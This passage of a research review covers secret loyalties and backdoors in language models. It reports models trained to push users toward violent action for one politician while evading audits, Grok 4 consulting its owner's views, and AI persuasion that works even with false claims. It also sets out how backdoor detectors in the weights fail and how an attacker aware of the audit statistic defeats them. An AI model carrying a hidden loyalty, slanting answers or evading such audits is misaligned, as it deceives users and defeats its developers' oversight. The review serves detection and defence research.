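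If political slant follows the same pattern, a strong slant on one war should produce a weaker one on related subjects, where a tester might find it. The evidence for this is thin, because Mukherjee and colleagues studied traits such as unsafe behaviour rather than political slant, and Yan and colleagues found little effect when they asked their backdoored models about comparable subjects.

### Secret loyalty

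Model spinning and virtual prompts both start with an instruction about what the output should be like, while a secret loyalty starts with a beneficiary, called the principal. A secret loyalty must be both deliberate and undisclosed.

Intent is the hardest part of this definition to establish. In July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to be consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, cites a case of this kind as a sign of what an undisclosed loyalty might look like. But xAI said the behaviour was unintended and arose because the model had information about which company had made it. If that is right, Grok 4 was not secretly loyal in the strict sense, although its users got much the same answers as if it had been.

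In *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues sort loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour. Action breadth is how far the model chooses what to do, rather than carrying out something the attacker specified. For the history tutor, these two dimensions give four cases.

| | The attacker fixed the action | The model chooses the action |
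|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | When the war comes up, the tutor always adds the same favourable claim | When the war comes up, the tutor does whatever would help the government most, such as leaving out a massacre or recommending a friendly book |
| **Broad activation** | The tutor works the same claim into any lesson it can | The tutor looks for ways to help the government in every conversation, including ones about essay marks or university applications |

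Model spinning and virtual prompts fall somewhere in the top row. The attacker chooses the direction of the slant, and the model generates wording to fit each question.

### The loyalties researchers have built

For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built what they describe as the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty. They fine-tuned the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. When a user showed extreme views that could lead to actions benefiting a particular politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

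In 200 test conversations that met the condition, each model showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. It did so in at most 2.5% of conversations that lacked the condition, and at most 1% of those about a different politician. The results did not depend on model size.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* cites this study as evidence that a trained loyalty need not affect other behaviour. That is true of the three main models, but a fourth, trained differently, also acted for the wrong politician in 19 of 100 conversations, mostly for politicians whose politics resembled those of the intended one. Lamerton and Roger think the true figure is nearer 13, because their automated judge wrongly flagged some answers.

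The loyalty was also less dependable outside the prepared conversations. When an automated auditor that knew both the politician and the condition improvised its own conversations, each of the three models showed the loyalty in 40% to 50% of 20 attempts. The result for the 1.5-billion-parameter model means very little, because the original, untampered version gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its attempts.

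The payload was also blatant, since any reader would notice a chatbot recommending sabotage. The study shows that a model can learn to act for one politician and not another, under a condition more flexible than a specific phrase, but not that it can subtly serve a principal across many kinds of conversation.

### A separate threat or a broader backdoor

Lamerton and Roger call secret loyalties "a specific kind of backdoor" in the post *Narrow secret loyalty dodges black box audits*, and their paper places both on a spectrum. Banerjee and Aarne go further, arguing that the main difference is how capable the model is and that the attack itself may be technically identical. The same poisoned data that produces a simple bias in today's model could produce strategic behaviour in a later one.

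*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* considers a different objection. A sceptic might say that secret loyalty is just another form of misalignment, and nothing new, because safety researchers have worried about AIs with hidden goals for a decade.

Kwon and colleagues reply that a secret loyalty, unlike accidental misalignment, has a specific beneficiary. Defenders can therefore start by listing the possible beneficiaries, or principals, whereas nobody could draw up a similar list of possible trigger phrases. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* puts the number of high-priority principals at about 25, mostly senior officials and the heads of AI companies, or between 500 and 2,000 lower-priority ones if every technical insider counts.

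A short list of principals is of limited help because the tester still has to guess the conditions. Lamerton and Roger point out that the work grows with the number of principals multiplied by the number of conditions. Testing 25 principals under 1,000 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take half a million conversations.

In their study, a loyalty was also harder to plant than a simple backdoor. A backdoor that gives a fixed reply to a fixed phrase reached a success rate of 100% in the 7-billion-parameter model, while the loyalty needed more than 60 times as many training examples to reach 70%. They attribute the gap to the complexity of the behaviour. But a large model already contains information about a government and its aims, so an attacker doesn't have to teach it that. The experiments by Betley, Cocola and colleagues suggest that a model can infer a great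 deal from a few hints.

Whether the history tutor's slant is called a backdoor with a flexible payload or a narrow loyalty to a government, a tester would look for it by asking about that war and comparing the answers with those about other wars. The distinction matters more when a wider range of inputs can activate the behavior. A model that decides when to act has no fixed trigger, so a method that searches for one could fail even if it worked perfectly on ordinary backdoors.

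### Loyalties that remain conjecture

Nobody has publicly demonstrated a model in the bottom-right corner of the table, one that looks in every conversation for a chance to help its principal and chooses its own methods. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for an attacker, but may gain them soon.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* lists the conditions that would all have to hold before such a loyalty could do catastrophic harm. Training would have to produce the loyalty the attacker intended, which is already possible or nearly so, according to the post. The model would have to hide the loyalty from its developer, which the post describes as the least certain condition. The model would also need enough ability and a position in which to use it. According to the post, AI that can carry out AI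 research will probably meet this last condition first, because it could pass the loyalty on to its successors.

These conditions concern catastrophe, but giving a biased schoolbook answer requires much less. The tutor would only have to do what Alpaca did in 2023, more subtly and on a subject testers were unlikely to examine closely. It could do this without planning ahead or recognizing that it was being tested.

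Researchers also disagree about how hard such loyalties are to detect today. In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026), Forethought guessed that black-box testing could probably catch a secret loyalty in current models. In May, Lamerton and Roger reported that such tests mostly missed even the narrow loyalty they had built.

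## How far one slanted model could reach and sway people

The harm a slanted model could do depends on how many people read its slanted answers and how much those answers shift their opinions. Published usage figures give a fair idea of reach. Influence is harder to estimate, because researchers have mostly tested adults and have seldom followed up with them more than a month later.

### How many people one model serves

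More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, up from 900 million in February 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that cites Bloomberg. People also use it more often and for a wider range of tasks over time, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

A backdoor in one model would reach only some ChatGPT users, because ChatGPT runs on several models. OpenAI also replaces its models often, so an attacker would lose that audience when the company retired the affected version, unless the next version acquired the same behaviour.

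The audience of an open-weight model is harder to count because anyone can build a product on a downloaded copy without telling the developer. One download could serve a single hobbyist or a whole school system. If a popular base model had a backdoor, every product built on it could inherit the backdoor, though fine-tuning might weaken it in some.

Many pupils use AI whether or not their school provides it. In a survey of 5,000 students aged 13 to 19 in ten European countries, 79% had used AI for homework or assignments, and 47% said they had received guidance on how to use it. The figures come from *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of a report by OpenAI, which has an interest in the subject because it sells ChatGPT to schools.

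Estonia has built a national programme around one supplier's product. It gave nearly 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades free access to ChatGPT, according to PCWPlus' *Ingyenes ChatGPT hozzáférést biztosít húszezer diáknak Észtország*, a Hungarian report. The programme's learning app for students scored only 3.07 out of 5 for satisfaction among 182 respondents, according to a Korean summary. Teachers seem keener, since 794 of the 828 who answered a survey had used AI in their work. A slant could therefore reach pupils through a teacher's worksheet, even if they never opened the chatbot themselves.

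Companies can also expand access quickly. In August 2026 Google made its Gemini chatbot available to American school pupils of all ages. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) describes schools trying to decide whether to allow it.

Some school systems are instead restricting AI use. In September 2026 New York City announced a moratorium on generative AI in school for nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the city's enrolment (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). That is about 30 times the number of pupils in Estonia's programme. Los Angeles, the second-largest US district, announced its own moratorium the same week.

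It is hard to know how long these restrictions will last. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that both districts blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its release in late 2022 and were reconsidering by the following August. Restrictions on AI use at school also do little to limit students' use of it for homework.

### A million pupils and one subject

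Suppose a million pupils each ask a general tutor ten questions a day, and one question in 10,000 is on the affected subject. If every answer on that subject is slanted, the daily total is:

1,000,000 × 10 × (1 / 10,000) = 1,000 slanted answers

At the history tutor's attack success rate of 85%, the figure would be 850. A much larger share of the questions put to the tutor, one in 500, were also about the war, because it taught only history. At that rate, a million pupils would ask 20,000 such questions a day.

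A thousand slanted answers a day would reach only a small share of the pupils. Over a school year of 190 days, that comes to 190,000 answers, or about one for every five pupils. If they were spread at random among the pupils, more than 80% would see none that year.

Real questions would come from fewer pupils, because pupils ask about a war when they are studying it. If each of them asked ten questions, the same 190,000 answers would go to 19,000 pupils, who might get much of what they know about the war from the tutor. The other 981,000 would be unaffected. Each answer also gives somebody a chance to notice the slant, so reaching more pupils increases the attacker's risk of discovery.

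### Whether slanted answers change minds

The experiment closest to the history tutor is in Shu, Karell and colleagues' March 2026 paper, *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. In it, 1,912 Americans read short accounts of two events, a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to university departments of ethnic studies. Some people read Wikipedia's accounts. Others read accurate accounts by GPT-4o with a liberal framing, a conservative framing or the model's default framing. Everyone then gave opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

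Readers given Wikipedia's text averaged 3.47. The liberal accounts raised the average to 3.67 (0.28 standard deviations) and the conservative ones lowered it to 3.36 (0.13 standard deviations), both small effects. The liberal framing moved readers of every political outlook, but the conservative framing had a statistically clear effect only on readers who were already conservative. The default accounts raised the average to 3.57, though nobody had asked the model for a slant.

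The study covered only two events and measured readers' opinions right after they read the accounts. It matters for the tutor because the accounts contained no false statements, so a fact-checker would have passed them, and because they changed opinions about more than the two events.

Tutors also help with writing, which may influence people more strongly. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2025) tested 2,582 people in two experiments. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, and some had an AI that suggested how to finish their sentences, always favouring one side. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, those people's views were almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than the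 views of people who wrote without it. The shift appeared even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of those who had help called it "reasonable and balanced".

In an earlier version of this experiment, more than 1,500 people were asked whether social media is good for society. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant.

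The largest experiments, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), tested conversations in which the AI was trying to persuade. In them, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions, for about nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message by the same model. A tutor's answer to a single question is probably closer to the short message.

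In a study *Nature* published the same month, more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in the 2024 election. *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (Science News) and *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) disagree about which candidate's supporters moved further, but both put the larger shift at just under 4 points out of 100. In Canada and Poland, opponents of the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points. The chats rarely changed how anyone planned to vote.

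In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and found that AI models were more persuasive than professional canvassers and elite debaters, including world champions. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

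The table converts the results to a common scale of 0 to 100.

| Study | People | What they were exposed to | Immediate shift | Shift remaining later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | 1,912 | Slanted accounts of two events | 3 to 5 points | Not reported |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | 2,582 | Biased writing suggestions | About 12 points | Not reported |
| *Nature* study, US part, from Science News | Over 2,300 | A six-minute chat | About 2 to 4 points | Weaker but present after a month |
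| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | A nine-minute chat | About 9 points with GPT-4o | 36% to 42% of the shift after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 6,923 | A chat of about 14 minutes | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

The comparison is rough because the studies asked different questions and used different control groups. Still, every study found a shift, though most were modest. Experiments with an openly one-sided chatbot probably overstate what a tutor could do in one answer, because students would notice the slant if a tutor argued that hard.

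The two studies led by Hackenburg also help explain why AI persuades people. In the 2025 study, models were more persuasive when told to provide plenty of information than when told to use stories or moral appeals. In the 2026 study, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. When the researchers limited the AI to messages about as short and slow as a debater's, its advantage over the debaters disappeared.

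The claims did not have to be true. Participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate, and people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. A tutor normally gives pupils a lot of information, and pupils who feel they have learned something from a slanted answer have little reason to question it.

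### One conversation and several years of tutoring

None of these experiments lasted as long as a school course. In the longest follow-up, from the 2026 study, only 14% of the AI's effect remained after 5 to 10 months. A single slanted answer in October might therefore have little influence by the summer exam.

Repetition could change that, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. Suppose a pupil had five slanted conversations about the war over several years, and each left a lasting shift of 2 points. If the shifts added up, the lasting difference would be 10 points. If each conversation only restored what had faded, it would be about 2 points. Daniel Karell, the senior author of the history study, thinks the effects "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*,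 but his experiment did not test this.

Another gap is that both studies led by Hackenburg recruited only adults, who mostly had some opinion for the AI to change. A 14-year-old may have no opinion about a war before the tutor describes it. The tutor's account could be more influential as a result, because it would be the first one the pupil heard, or less influential, because the pupil might memorise it for a test and then forget it.

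The setting also matters, because researchers paid the participants to sit through a political discussion, whereas a pupil may skim an answer for a single date. Pupils also have teachers, textbooks and parents who may contradict the tutor. But a pupil who writes an essay with the tutor's help has to put the slanted account into their own words, and the writing experiments suggest that this kind of help can change people's opinions even when they reject the suggestions.

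An AI tutor that had taught a pupil for years could tailor its slant to that pupil, though the evidence so far suggests this would add little. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models facts about each person, such as age, party and initial opinion, which increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. But years of conversations would reveal far more than those few facts.

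Small shifts can matter when enough people are affected. Mor Naaman, who worked on the writing experiments, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip a US election. He means people who change their vote, so his figure isn't comparable to the 19,000 pupils a year in the exposure example, most of whom would be too young to vote and would shift by only a few points. A slanted school tutor is more likely to gradually change what a generation takes for granted about one subject, which is much harder to measure than an election result.

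### Political slant in models people already use

Several widely used models have given slanted political answers, and the known causes differ. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted racist and antisemitic material on the social network X. Shu and colleagues attribute the posts to a change in Grok's instructions that permitted "politically incorrect" claims. The posts were public, so people noticed quickly.

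In the same month, users discovered that Grok 4 was consulting Elon Musk's opinions, a behavior xAI called unintended. They noticed because Grok 4 displayed its searches as it worked, and some were for Musk's own posts. If the interface had hidden the searches, users would have found it much harder to work out the reason for any slant in the answers.

A third case is GPT-4o, whose history summaries lean liberal by default. Shu and colleagues found the same lean in its accounts of similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots, and the lean persisted when they gave the model simpler instructions. They don't identify a cause, but they note that bias can enter at several stages of training, sometimes unintentionally, and can be difficult to remove.

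None of these cases is evidence of a planted backdoor. Altered instructions explain the offensive posts, xAI has given an innocent explanation for the searches, and GPT-4o's lean appeared across many subjects without a trigger. The cases do suggest that the public is more likely to catch a slant that is offensive or leaves a visible trail, which is how people spotted Grok's behaviour. Establishing the effect of GPT-4o's framing took a controlled comparison with Wikipedia, and a backdoor that slanted answers about one war would look much more like that framing than like Grok's behaviour.

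### Easier ways to influence the public

A person who wants to influence the public has simpler tools than a backdoor. The owner of a popular chatbot can tell it what to say and change those instructions the next day. Search engines and social networks can promote some pages over others. A company can publish its own reference work, as xAI has done with Grokipedia, and anyone with money can buy advertisements. These methods don't require training a hidden behaviour that may spread to other subjects or disappear when the developer replaces the model.

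An advertisement can reach more people than a backdoor triggered by a subject, because the backdoor affects only people who ask about that subject, while the advertisement also reaches people with no interest in it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how many people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

The owner of a major assistant would often have little reason to use a backdoor. An outsider, a supplier or a junior employee may have more reason, because they can't set the chatbot's instructions or decide what a search engine shows. A foreign government could buy advertisements, but readers might discount them once they knew who had paid.

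The usual reply is that people cannot object to a loyalty that is hidden from them. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny might deal with open loyalties, but that secret ones are designed to evade all three.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, published in October 2026 as *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, gives some idea of how much a person gains from knowing about a bias. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a mistaken belief about economics, judged by the consensus among academic economists. Each had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to correct the belief. Some first read a warning that the model was biased against their political party.

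The strongest warning reduced the change in belief by 28%, and people who had read it argued back more. Among those who held their belief strongly, the share who abandoned it fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. This only partly supports the reply, because nearly three-quarters of the persuasive effect remained. The chatbot was also arguing for the economists' consensus, so people might resist a misleading account more or less than this.

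Less specific warnings seem to protect people even less. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, a February 2026 study, AI-written messages moved opinions by 9.74 points out of 100, and telling people that an AI had written them made no significant difference. In the writing experiments, a disclaimer that the AI can make mistakes, like the ones chatbots already carry, did not protect people either, and a pupil couldn't learn from it which way an AI tutor's answers are slanted on a particular war.

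Concealment probably matters more because it keeps institutions from responding than because it leaves pupils unwarned. A warned pupil might still absorb most of the slant, but a school that discovered it could stop using the tutor, ending the exposure for everyone there, and the tutoring company could switch to another base model. An owner could hide a slant from pupils and schools in a private system prompt, but the company's staff could still read it. A backdoor in a base model can escape the staff's notice too, so the people best placed to fix the product wouldn't know anything was wrong with it.

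## Why inspecting the weights is unreliable

The tutoring company's staff could look for the slant in their model's weights instead of waiting for a pupil to ask about the war. They would not have to guess the trigger or run a model they distrust. Researchers have found backdoors this way, sometimes without error. But the same methods have failed on other models, and a defender usually can't tell in advance whether they will work.

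### How weights differ from source code

A reviewer can't check a model's weights the way they can check an ordinary program line by line, because the weights don't each do a definite job and the reviewer doesn't know what they are for.

One behaviour depends on many weights at once. In a small model with a backdoor, Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that a detector had examined, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. No group of four neighbouring layers was essential to the backdoor. In three models, the behaviour stopped only after Khilar restored the first 7, 9 and 15 layers respectively.

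Each weight also contributes to many behaviours. Reese and colleagues note that a single neuron in a language model, one of the nodes that the weights connect, often responds to several unrelated things. A weight that helps the model excuse a government's conduct in the war may also help it explain Roman aqueducts, so an inspector can't label the weight as harmful or harmless.

Even a weight's position means little. Suppose one layer computes f(W<sub>1</sub>x), where x is the input and f acts on each neuron separately, and the next layer multiplies the result by W<sub>2</sub>. Let P be a matrix that shuffles the order of the neurons. Then:

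W<sub>2</sub>P<sup>T</sup> f(PW<sub>1</sub>x) = W<sub>2</sub> f(W<sub>1</sub>x)

Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, moves a model's weights to different positions, but the model still gives exactly the same answers. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000! possible orders, a number with 2,568 digits. Two models trained separately can therefore behave alike even if their weights don't match at any position.

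The inspector also lacks a specification of what the model was meant to do. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) gives the example of a team that asks a supplier to move its code to a new internal web domain. The supplier trains the model to replace one address with another, which an attacker might also do. Similarly, the tutoring company might have trained its tutor to describe massacres less graphically to 12-year-olds. Whether a narrow rule about one war is a backdoor depends on what the company asked for, and the weights contain no record of that request.

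Backdoors are harder to find in the weights of large models because these models have spare capacity. Reese and colleagues explain that when a network needs all its weights for a difficult task, a backdoor has to change some of them noticeably. In a network far bigger than its task requires, the backdoor's effect on the weights is lost among variations that don't affect the task.

### Comparing a model with its base

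A backdoored model is much easier to identify when it can be compared with a clean one. In an earlier pilot, Bulut gave a leading AI model pairs of small fine-tuned models, one backdoored and one clean, and it picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged each model alone, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones.

A company that receives a fine-tuned model will rarely have a clean version of it for comparison, but it may have the base model. The difference in weights between the fine-tuned and base models, ΔW, is still hard to interpret because fine-tuning changes a model in similar ways whatever it is trained to do. Khilar measured how strongly ΔW acted on each token in the vocabulary for two unrelated clean models made from the same base, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.78. Most of what looked unusual in either model was therefore a property of the base,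 so an inspector also needs several clean fine-tuned models to learn what is normal.

Subtracting the base weights doesn't help if the backdoor is in the base. Suppose a rogue employee of the original developer planted the slant, and the tutoring company then fine-tuned the model on lesson material. The company's model is W<sub>base</sub> + ΔW, and the slant is in W<sub>base</sub>. Subtracting W<sub>base</sub> removes the slant and leaves only ΔW, the effect of the lessons. An inspector could understand every number in ΔW and correctly find nothing wrong with it, even though the tutor is still slanted.

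Khilar and Bulut both assume that the defender trusts the base model. The tutoring company has no independent reason to trust it, and can't easily use another model for the comparison, because the weights of a separately trained model would differ everywhere. The developer's own staff can compare a model with its earlier checkpoints. But if the pretraining data was poisoned, the backdoor may have formed gradually, with no clean checkpoint just before it appeared.

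Comparing hashes is a simple and dependable way for anyone to check whether a model on a public hub is identical to the developer's original. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any number in the file changes. This check would have exposed the altered copy in the PoisonGPT demonstration. However, a matching hash only confirms that the two files are identical, so if the original has a backdoor, the copy has it too.

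### The TrojAI programme

The largest test of weight inspection so far was TrojAI, a research programme that Reese and colleagues describe. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, started it in 2020 and published the final report in January 2026. In each round, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, trained clean and backdoored models. Research teams developed detectors using labelled examples, then submitted them for testing on unseen models.

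The programme's main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

One of the simplest detectors was a linear classifier. It arranges all of a model's weights in one long list, T, and multiplies each by a coefficient. Adding up the results and a constant b gives a total, which it converts into a probability:

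probability of a backdoor = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(c·T + b)</sup>)

Training on labelled models sets the coefficients c. Because each model has far more weights than there are models in the collection, the team first subtracted a reference model's weights and kept only the 1,000 or so weights that best separated clean models from backdoored ones. The classifier relies on some weights tending to be higher or lower in backdoored models, so no one has to know what any weight does.

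| Task of the models | Labelled models | AUC of the linear classifier | Best AUC of another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in images (round 10) | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Recognising images (round 11) | 288 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Finding objects in images (round 13) | 121 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Acting in a simulated environment (round 14) | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answering questions in text (round 15) | 120 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
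| Acting in a simulated environment (round 16) | 222 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

These results are impressive for such a simple method, except in round 13, where the classifier failed even though it had scored 0.96 on the same kind of task three rounds earlier. Another team, whose method also failed in round 13, suspected that the triggers were too varied to leave a consistent mark on the weights.

A second weight-based detector, which used summary statistics such as the average and spread of each layer's weights, performed similarly. It scored 0.99 in two rounds of malware detection but 0.72 in a third, and it was occasionally very confident about a wrong answer. A defender with one suspect model can't know whether it resembles the models in the 0.99 rounds or those in the 0.72 round.

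### The need for labelled models

These detectors learn from models already known to be clean or backdoored, which somebody has to supply. Supplying them takes few resources when the models are very small image classifiers, and in one experiment 20 examples were enough for an AUC above 0.95. To use the same approach on its tutor, the company would have to train dozens of versions of a large language model and put backdoors in many of them. Reese and colleagues report that good reference models became harder to produce as the models grew.

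The example models must also resemble the model being inspected. Detectors in the programme easily overfitted to the models they were trained on, and many were very sensitive to details such as how long a model had trained. The arbitrary order of neurons also made detection harder. On one set of image classifiers trained from random weights, the linear classifier scored only 0.54. Sorting the numbers in each block of weights by size raised this to 0.87, because the order of the neurons no longer mattered. But sorting also discards information about position, and it lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80 on one group of models that shared a starting point.

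The classifier gives a probability but doesn't identify the trigger or the payload. Even if the probability were high, the company's staff couldn't show the supplier what was wrong or tell schools which lessons to distrust.

### Larger models and weaker backdoors

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models and becomes much less effective on large, complex ones. In one comparison, detection became less accurate as model size increased, even though the task and type of trigger stayed the same. They are cautious about the cause because larger models have more features to analyze, so a detector needs more examples to learn from, and because the models differed in design as well as size.

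The programme also tested only models much smaller than the largest in public use. Reese and colleagues list models with more than seven billion parameters among the areas outside the scope of its evaluations.

Most of the backdoors were also very reliable, which may have made them easier to find. In a round on large language models, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time, and the best detectors from four teams all reached an AUC of 1.00, regardless of method. The evaluators then tried those detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Performance varied widely and at worst was about as good as guessing. The history tutor's backdoor, which worked 85% of the time, would have been too unreliable for the official round. Twelve models is a small sample, though, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors reduced the typical detector's AUC by less than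 0.05.

### Natural trojans

The false shortcuts that clean models learn by accident, which the programme called natural trojans, can also mislead a detector. Reese and colleagues imagine a system that identifies buildings in aerial photographs. Most of the schools in its training data have a football pitch nearby and most of the military bases do not, so it learns to treat a pitch as a sign of a school. An army that knew this could build a pitch on its base to make the system more likely to label it a school.

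One of the programme's teams tested how serious such weaknesses are by searching for small patches that would make traffic-sign classifiers misread a sign. It found patches that worked on clean models as well as on backdoored ones. Apart from rediscovered triggers, none of the patches resembling the planted triggers worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers themselves worked nearly every time.

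Reese and colleagues infer that planted triggers are a different class of problem from natural ones, and that natural ones probably did not distort the programme's scores. They also say that natural trojans often led to false positives. Both can be true, because a detector can wrongly flag some clean models and still rank most backdoored models above them.

Very few researchers have studied natural trojans in language models, so it is unclear how far this applies to them. Bulut notes that the clean models in published tests of detectors do ordinary tasks. As far as Bulut knows, none has a harmless rule that changes its answers as narrowly as a backdoor would. Published false positive rates may therefore understate how often detectors would wrongly flag the models that companies customise.

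### Detectors for adapters

An adapter seems easier to inspect than a whole model because it is a small file that contains only the changes to a base model, and anyone can check the base model's hash. Public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested a simple detector on adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. An adapter consists of changes to many separate matrices in the base model. The detector measures the size of each change by taking the square root of the sum of its squared entries, then adjusts for the matrix's dimensions. The score is the standard deviation of these sizes, so a high score means that the adapter changed some matrices much more than others.

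In a collection of 34 adapters, this number perfectly separated the backdoored ones from the clean ones (AUC 1.00). For adapters to a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, the AUC was 0.65, and none of the related statistics Lelle tried exceeded 0.70. At the larger size, the random numbers that training started from affected the score more than the poisoned examples did.

The figure of 0.65 is imprecise because the larger test had only 4 clean adapters and 19 backdoored ones. The backdoored adapter scored higher in about 49 of the 76 possible pairs of one backdoored and one clean adapter. A few more clean adapters could change the result considerably, but the perfect separation at 1.5 billion parameters did not hold in the larger test.

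The detector also needed new settings for other kinds of adapter. A cut-off chosen for medium-sized adapters missed every backdoored adapter in a smaller format and flagged every clean one in a larger format. On a model from a different family, the detector's statistic, the spread of the changes, scored 0.56, while their average size scored 1.00. That test included only six adapters, so one of several statistics could have separated them by luck. By contrast, a check that ran the adapters on test inputs kept working across model sizes and families without adjustment.

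More elaborate detectors need more examples. Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, tested one on three base models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. According to Khilar, it needed 400 clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones for each base model. To check a single adapter from a contractor, a company would first have to make 500 of its own, and the 100 poisoned ones would cover only the attacks it had thought of.

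### Finding a trigger word in the weights

Two studies from November 2026 are the best evidence that weight inspection can work without a collection of backdoored models. Khilar's study goes further than the classifiers because it identifies part of the trigger.

The idea is that if fine-tuning taught a model to watch for a particular token, the weight changes should affect that token unusually strongly. Let x<sub>k</sub> be the numbers that represent token k when it reaches a given layer. Multiplying them by the weight change gives ΔWx<sub>k</sub>, and the size of the result is the token's raw score, σ(k). Because clean models share so much of this pattern, Khilar compares the score with those from clean fine-tuned models:

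z(k) = (σ(k) − average clean score for k) / (standard deviation of clean scores for k)

The detector outputs the token with the highest z. It requires running the trusted base model to obtain x<sub>k</sub>, but not the suspect model. In three cases where Khilar tested the method with and without the comparison to clean models, it found the trigger every time with the comparison and never without it.

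Khilar fixed the procedure, then tested it on triggers created afterwards. In all 14 backdoored models, from two families, the top answer was one of the trigger's tokens. For one family, the procedure had 49,152 tokens to choose from. But when the attacker knew which statistic the auditor would use, the procedure recovered the trigger in none of the models, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

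The method can also report a backdoor where none exists. It flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a different setting from the auditor's reference models. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size, the method flagged none of the six.

Khilar's models had at most 0.5 billion parameters, and all of them learned one artificial task with a single type of payload. The triggers were unusual phrases, which suits a method that looks for one token with an abnormal score. People refer to a war through dozens of names, places and dates, and ordinary history lessons would also strengthen the model's reaction to them. The method might therefore find nothing unusual in the tutor, or it might flag a tutor that has no backdoor. Khilar's experiments don't test either possibility.

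### An AI reviewer with a written brief

Bulut's study addresses the missing specification. In its setup, a team trusts a base model and receives an update, a fine-tuned version of that model, from a supplier. The team also has a brief, a few sentences describing what the update is supposed to change. A script turns the difference in weights between the two models into a one-page list of the tokens the update affects most. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reads the page and the brief and judges whether the update does anything relevant to security that the brief does not cover.

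The updates were versions of Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model, fine-tuned to write computer code. The main backdoor made that code send its web requests to the wrong address. For comparison, Bulut gave the same reviewer the results of a check that took little compute. It ran the base model and the update on six ordinary tasks and listed the tokens the update had made at least twice as likely.

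| Updates | Flagged from the weights | Flagged from the cheap check |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, all layers fine-tuned | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean, all layers fine-tuned | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

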